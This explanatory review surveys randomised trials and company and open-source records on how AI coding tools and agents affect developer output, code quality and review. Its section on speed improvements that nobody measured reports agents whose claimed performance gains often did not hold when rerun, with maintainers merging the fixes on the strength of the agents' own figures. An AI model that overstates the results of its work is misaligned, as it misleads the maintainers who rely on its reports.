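METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

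METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

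Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. The saving across all ten is 24.5%, but if the developer leaves those three out, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The time spent on a task had also become harder to define, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. The agent can appear to save time or not, depending on whether they count those minutes.

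METR thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for how much. That reading seems right. The first trial's 19% slowdown comes from early-2025 tools, so it isn't a sound estimate for the agents of late 2026.

Surveys avoid the problem of forbidding AI, but developers' answers show the same optimism as in the first trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would be slow to build by hand but adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who presumably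 knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Another solution is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can keep up with new models, but it measures only how much the newer model helps compared with the older one. Participants also competed on how fast the program ran, which does not show whether it would be easy to change afterwards.

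### Company trials that found more output

Most other trials have found that AI helps. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that participants could see the tests and that the model's training data probably contained many similar programs. A trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic task in C++. Borg and colleagues say it covered 96 developers and three AI features: code completion, smart pasting and a chatbot. Developers with AI were 21% faster.

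The largest trials, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), took place during ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Each company gave a random group access to a code-completion assistant. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 points; 95% interval about 6% to 46%). The individual experiments were noisy and their results differed. A field experiment by Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) found 55% more output, measured in lines of code.

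| Trial | Work | What the researchers counted | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small JavaScript program | Time | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | One C++ task at Google | Time | 21% faster |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Ordinary company work | Lines of code | 55% more |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Completed tasks, as pull requests | 26% more |
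| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own open-source projects | Time per task | 19% slower |

If the tasks stayed the same size, completing 26% more of them in the same hours would mean spending 21% less time on each. That is far outside METR's interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the results. Familiarity doesn't explain it well either, since Becker and colleagues also classify the developers in Cui and colleagues' study as experienced and familiar with their code.

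The trials may have reached different results partly because they measured output differently. A developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work, and AI tends to write longer code, which inflates a count of lines. METR avoided this by fixing the list of tasks before random assignment. The older, weaker tools may also have carried less risk of a slowdown, because a programmer can dismiss a bad one-line suggestion in a second, while a bad patch that covers several files can waste an hour.

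Most of the evidence from companies on coding agents is not randomised. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) estimates that merged pull requests rose by about 24% among Microsoft engineers who chose to adopt these agents.

### Review time, quality and later maintenance

Developers can finish more tasks while their code gets worse, so it matters whether a trial also checked quality. METR's first trial checked it indirectly, because every change went through the project's usual review. After review, developers spent another 15 minutes on average on tasks done with AI and 9 on tasks done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pull requests looked similar in quality. In the second trial, however, some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could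 use AI. If so, the work done with AI was not equivalent to the work done without it, which makes the difference in times harder to interpret.

Other experiments have measured quality more directly, usually on small tasks. Borg and colleagues mention one in which participants with an AI assistant finished 42.3% faster and produced fewer bugs and signs of poor design. The participants who knew the least Python gained the most.

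METR's times don't include the time a colleague spends reviewing the code. If AI saves the author 20 minutes but adds 30 minutes to the review, the trial records a saving even though the team has lost time. This omission could be serious, because *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that reviews took longer after companies adopted agents, although the study did not use random assignment.

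In 2024, the health company TATA 1mg ran a randomised trial of how an AI tool that reviews pull requests affects review time. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that a third of the pull requests got an AI review and the rest formed two control groups. Any difference between the control groups shows how much review times vary by chance. The analysis dropped the largest quarter of pull requests, where review is probably hardest. The trial tested an AI reviewer rather than AI-written code, so it can't show whether coding agents make more work for reviewers.

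A well-run trial can show that a tool changed how long particular developers took on particular tasks, which a benchmark cannot do. But by the time the results appear, developers have often moved on to other tools. The paper on METR's first trial came out in July 2025, but participants had done most of their tasks in February and March, before Claude Opus 4 was released. The results of the trial that began that August came out the next February.

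Maintenance problems take even longer to appear, and trials normally stop when the code is finished or merged. Borg and colleagues' trial did include a second change, but it used a small program and tools from 2024. METR could study later maintenance without running a new trial. It has already assigned hundreds of real tasks at random, and the projects' later history is public, so researchers could count how often developers had to fix or rewrite the code from each group. The first trial had only 246 tasks, so they would probably detect only a large difference, but the evidence would come from working projects where developers had not chosen when to use AI.

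## Records from companies and open-source projects

Software projects keep a history of nearly every change, so researchers can study coding agents in ordinary work without running a trial. These records cover more people and longer periods than the randomised trials did. However, developers chose whether to use AI and what to use it for, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

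In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

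The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so AI's estimated effect is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a 25% increase.

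By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 46% above the starting level by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average effects of 14% and 18%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

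The main rival explanation is that developers changed how they worked in the same month they adopted AI, perhaps to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't raise the count by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers had no data on how useful the added code was.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain is not statistically significant. The newer codebases also use newer technology, so age may not be the cause. Few companies have such generous AI budgets or so many new codebases, and He and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as an upper bound.

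### What a revert rate catches and misses

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 40%, but the number of all pull requests rose by about 80%.

Teams usually revert a change that causes obvious trouble soon after the merge, such as a crash on the login page. They will probably fix a small fault with another patch, which doesn't change the revert rate. The revert rate also leaves out unnoticed faults and code that works but is hard to change. For example, the patch with the hard-coded Norwegian tax rate produces correct invoices, so nobody would have a reason to revert it. When it later causes wrong refunds, the team would probably correct or revert the refund function and might leave the original patch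 alone.

He and colleagues therefore also looked for bug fixes that the same author submitted in the same codebase soon after a merge. A fix within seven days was 5.3 percentage points more likely after a pull request labelled as AI-written than after other pull requests. But a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely, which suggests that these authors were busier. This check is better than the revert rate, but it misses fixes made by a colleague or three months later.

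Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written code, but the researchers could not tell which because they did not have the company's bug reports.

Changes in review make the stable revert rate harder to interpret. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

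| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People who read less of the code will notice fewer problems in it. He and colleagues conclude that the records are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out defects or maintenance costs that appear later.

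Human reviewers are commenting less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on other pull requests. Awan's study found a similar decline. Merge and revert rates from different years are hard to compare when the amount of review has changed.

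### More code but fewer additional releases

Developers can write much more code without releasing much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who used AI tools with similar developers who did not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The total gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

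For one generation of tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more finished releases, so the increase shrank at each step.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call weak links. Before a release, people have to decide what to build, review the changes, combine them and check that the result works. If AI speeds up only the coding, unfinished work accumulates at these other steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Zero would mean that neither can replace the other, and higher values mean that they are easier to substitute for each other.

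A simplified formula shows how strong this limit is. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other human work, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8 times its original level, and the human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by no more than 26%. With an elasticity of 1, the same 180% increase would raise output by 67%. The equal weights are an assumption, but they give a result close to the 30% rise in releases.

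Code review is probably one of the stages that delay work. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments originally took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company handled the extra volume mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

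The gap between commits and releases has other possible explanations. An agent may split the same work into more commits than a person would. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. Developers may have adopted AI just as they started a busy new project, and matching them with similar developers can't fully correct for that. Some of the extra commits could also be repairs to earlier AI-written code, which would mean more maintenance work.

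Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total usage. This makes it less likely that bigger releases conceal a large gain in useful software. The evidence is weak, though, because people have limited time for apps and could be spending the same hours on better ones.

### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers delegated to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

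The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The 25% figure is more relevant to production software. It is far below the 96.9% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but these tasks may be harder than the benchmark's, and the agents may have used other models.

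These are real tasks in private code, so agents are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But the only comparison is with earlier months at the same company, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents keep succeeding on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring rises from 30% to 70% of the delegated tasks, overall success rises from 41% to 63% even though the agents have not improved. Changes in delegation can also lower the success rate, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in what agents can do.

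An agent may finish a task alone and still produce poor code. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credit agents with useful contributions but complain about "AI slop". Success rates also depend on how a report defines success. According to The Rundown AI's summary, OpenAI's previous report excluded uncertain outcomes from its success charts, and more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Readers therefore can't compare success rates from different reports without checking whether they include tasks completed with help.

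### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, measured code quality as well as output. They found 806 open-source projects whose history shows when someone added settings for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that never added such settings but had the same main programming languages and similar recent activity.

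| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | No |
| Lines added per month | +29% | Yes |
| Warnings from a code analysis tool | +30% | Yes |
| Total cognitive complexity | +42% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | No |

The averages don't show that activity rose only briefly. Commits were 55% higher in the first month and about 15% higher in the second. After that, neither commits nor lines added were significantly higher, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

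Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they normally rise as a program grows. In a second analysis that followed each project's size over time, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the apparent decline in quality therefore seems to come from having more code, though the 9% rise suggests that the code itself also became somewhat more complex. Code that a project doesn't need still adds maintenance work.

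The researchers also found that projects with rising complexity added less code in the following month. This fits the idea that technical debt slows later work, but the effect is too small to explain why the gain disappeared so quickly. By their estimates, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the initial gain from Cursor, and it rose by only 42%.

More likely, many developers stopped using Cursor. A settings file shows only that someone tried it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing these settings. Warnings and complexity also increased more in projects where the people who edited the settings wrote most of the code, which makes it more plausible that Cursor caused the increases.

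Other AI tools could have made the comparison less clear. Up to 382 of the 806 projects that adopted Cursor may have used another tool, such as GitHub Copilot, and projects in the comparison group could have used them too. The results were similar, and somewhat stronger, among projects with no visible sign of other tools. A team may also have adopted Cursor because it was about to build something large, which would have added code and complexity anyway. Matching projects on past activity doesn't account for such plans.

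The gain at the company with the productivity target grew over nine months, while the gain in the open-source projects faded after two. Volunteers can easily drop a tool that frustrates them, but the company's engineers had a target to meet. The engineers also used later tools, since many of the open-source projects adopted Cursor before its agent mode became the default in February 2025. The fading gain is therefore a poor forecast for agents in late 2026. The company study didn't measure complexity or warnings, so it doesn't show whether the lasting increase in output brought a lasting increase in either.

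### Merge rates of agents' pull requests

AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, grew from 932,791 pull requests in its first 2026 release to 2.7 million in a later version. *Merged, Not Measured*, which uses the later version, notes that only 71,677 of these belong to projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub). The rest may include many personal experiments.

Merge rates vary widely between samples. He, Miller and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that nearly half of those needed human revision first. In that paper's own sample of changes meant to make programs faster, maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on. The paper also cites a 2021 study of older, simpler bots, in which maintainers merged 37% of the bots' pull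 requests, compared with 73% of people's.

Differences like these partly reflect where the agents work. In the sample of speed improvements, the merge rate was between 31% and 37% for agents with little or no success in a project so far, and 70% for agents with a good record there. It ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged other agent pull requests. The researchers categorized each fix's content, description, tests and measurements, and found no such difference between merged and rejected fixes. An agent could therefore have a high merge rate because its users work on projects that readily accept agent changes, or because they merge its changes into their own projects.

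Maintainers often give no reason for rejecting a pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* found no stated reason for 61% of the rejected speed improvements. It cites Peralta and colleagues' inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests, which found none for 33% of rejections. It also cites a study by Wang and Yang, which found that when reasons are available, incomplete work and inadequate testing are more common for AI-written pull requests than for others. A pull request closed without comment might contain bad code, duplicate another change or be an experiment its author abandoned.

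Acceptance is also weak evidence when nobody has read the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors without ownership of the code, and that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster when they came from contributors with little ownership than when they came from core members. In METR's experiment, a maintainer read every patch before accepting it, so the much lower acceptance rate there doesn't contradict a merge rate of 84% in live projects.

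Changes to code after a merge are more informative about maintainability. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) tracked how agents' code changed over time. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that developers later change agents' code more than human-written code. One possible reason is that the agents' code is poor. Another is that agents may work more often on young projects, where all code changes quickly.

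### Speed improvements that nobody measured

A performance fix is meant to make a program faster or reduce its memory use, and researchers can check whether it does by running the code. *Merged, Not Measured* collects 1,262 such fixes by six agents in 582 projects.

One example comes from Cal.com, an open-source scheduling program. The agent Devin rewrote a function that finds free appointment times and reported that a slow case now took about 70 milliseconds instead of six seconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, a second approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The claim may well be correct, but the maintainers apparently relied on Devin's figures and its test.

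Only 11% of the fixes in the collection came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers reran 30 merged fixes that had changed a test:

- 18 delivered the improvement.
- 3 made the program faster, but by less than the agent had claimed.
- 9 made no significant difference or made the program slower.

Of the same 30 fixes, 14 also changed what the program does on some input the tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a maintainer who merges a speed improvement normally expects the results to stay the same.

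With only 30 fixes, the true success rate for merged fixes of this kind could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. When the researchers reran the measurements the agent had reported for 23 rejected fixes, they confirmed only 6 of its claims. Maintainers may therefore be rejecting the weaker fixes, but the researchers selected and tested the two groups differently, so the rates are not directly comparable.

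The main gap in the evidence is that the researchers didn't rerun human fixes, which can also hurt performance. An earlier study they cite found that 16% of 98 human optimisations of JavaScript code made it slower in at least one JavaScript engine. In another study, 63.6% of 83 human pull requests about performance described some form of validation, compared with 45.7% of 324 from agents. Agents seem to provide less evidence for their fixes, but it isn't clear that their fixes fail more often.

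### Whether better models led to better results

Researchers could test directly whether benchmark gains carry over by using models with different scores in the same codebase and comparing the results. Among these records, the company study comes closest to such a test. Anthropic released three models during the study's last eight months, and the last two were large advances according to Anthropic's own benchmarks and outside evaluations. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much output changed at each release, after adjusting for how much each developer had already used AI. They also tested a date in August 2025 when no new model came out.

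| Date tested | Estimated change in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| August 2025, no release | −21% |
| September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −12% |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | −19% |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | +85% |

These results are not evidence for or against a link between benchmark scores and output. The method estimated that the first two models reduced output and the third nearly doubled it. But it also found a larger change at the date without a release than for either of the first two models, so it was clearly picking up something other than the releases. Developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI throughout this period, and the company's records don't show which model each person used. Better records might not solve the problem, because people switched models gradually while they were also using AI more.

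The other comparisons over time have similar problems. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains from later types of tools, but those tools differ in much more than the model, and developers chose which to use. OpenAI's success rates rose as its models improved, but its researchers may also have changed what they delegated. None of these results measures whether the code became easier to maintain.

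A company could run a better test by randomly assigning each new task to an older or a newer model, without telling reviewers which one wrote the code. METR's pilot assigned models at random, but it used one isolated research task instead of a shared codebase. At 44 pull requests per developer a month, a few hundred developers would produce enough work within weeks to detect a moderate difference in acceptance rates. To compare maintainability, the company would have to follow the same code for months and record how long later changes took and how many bugs they introduced.
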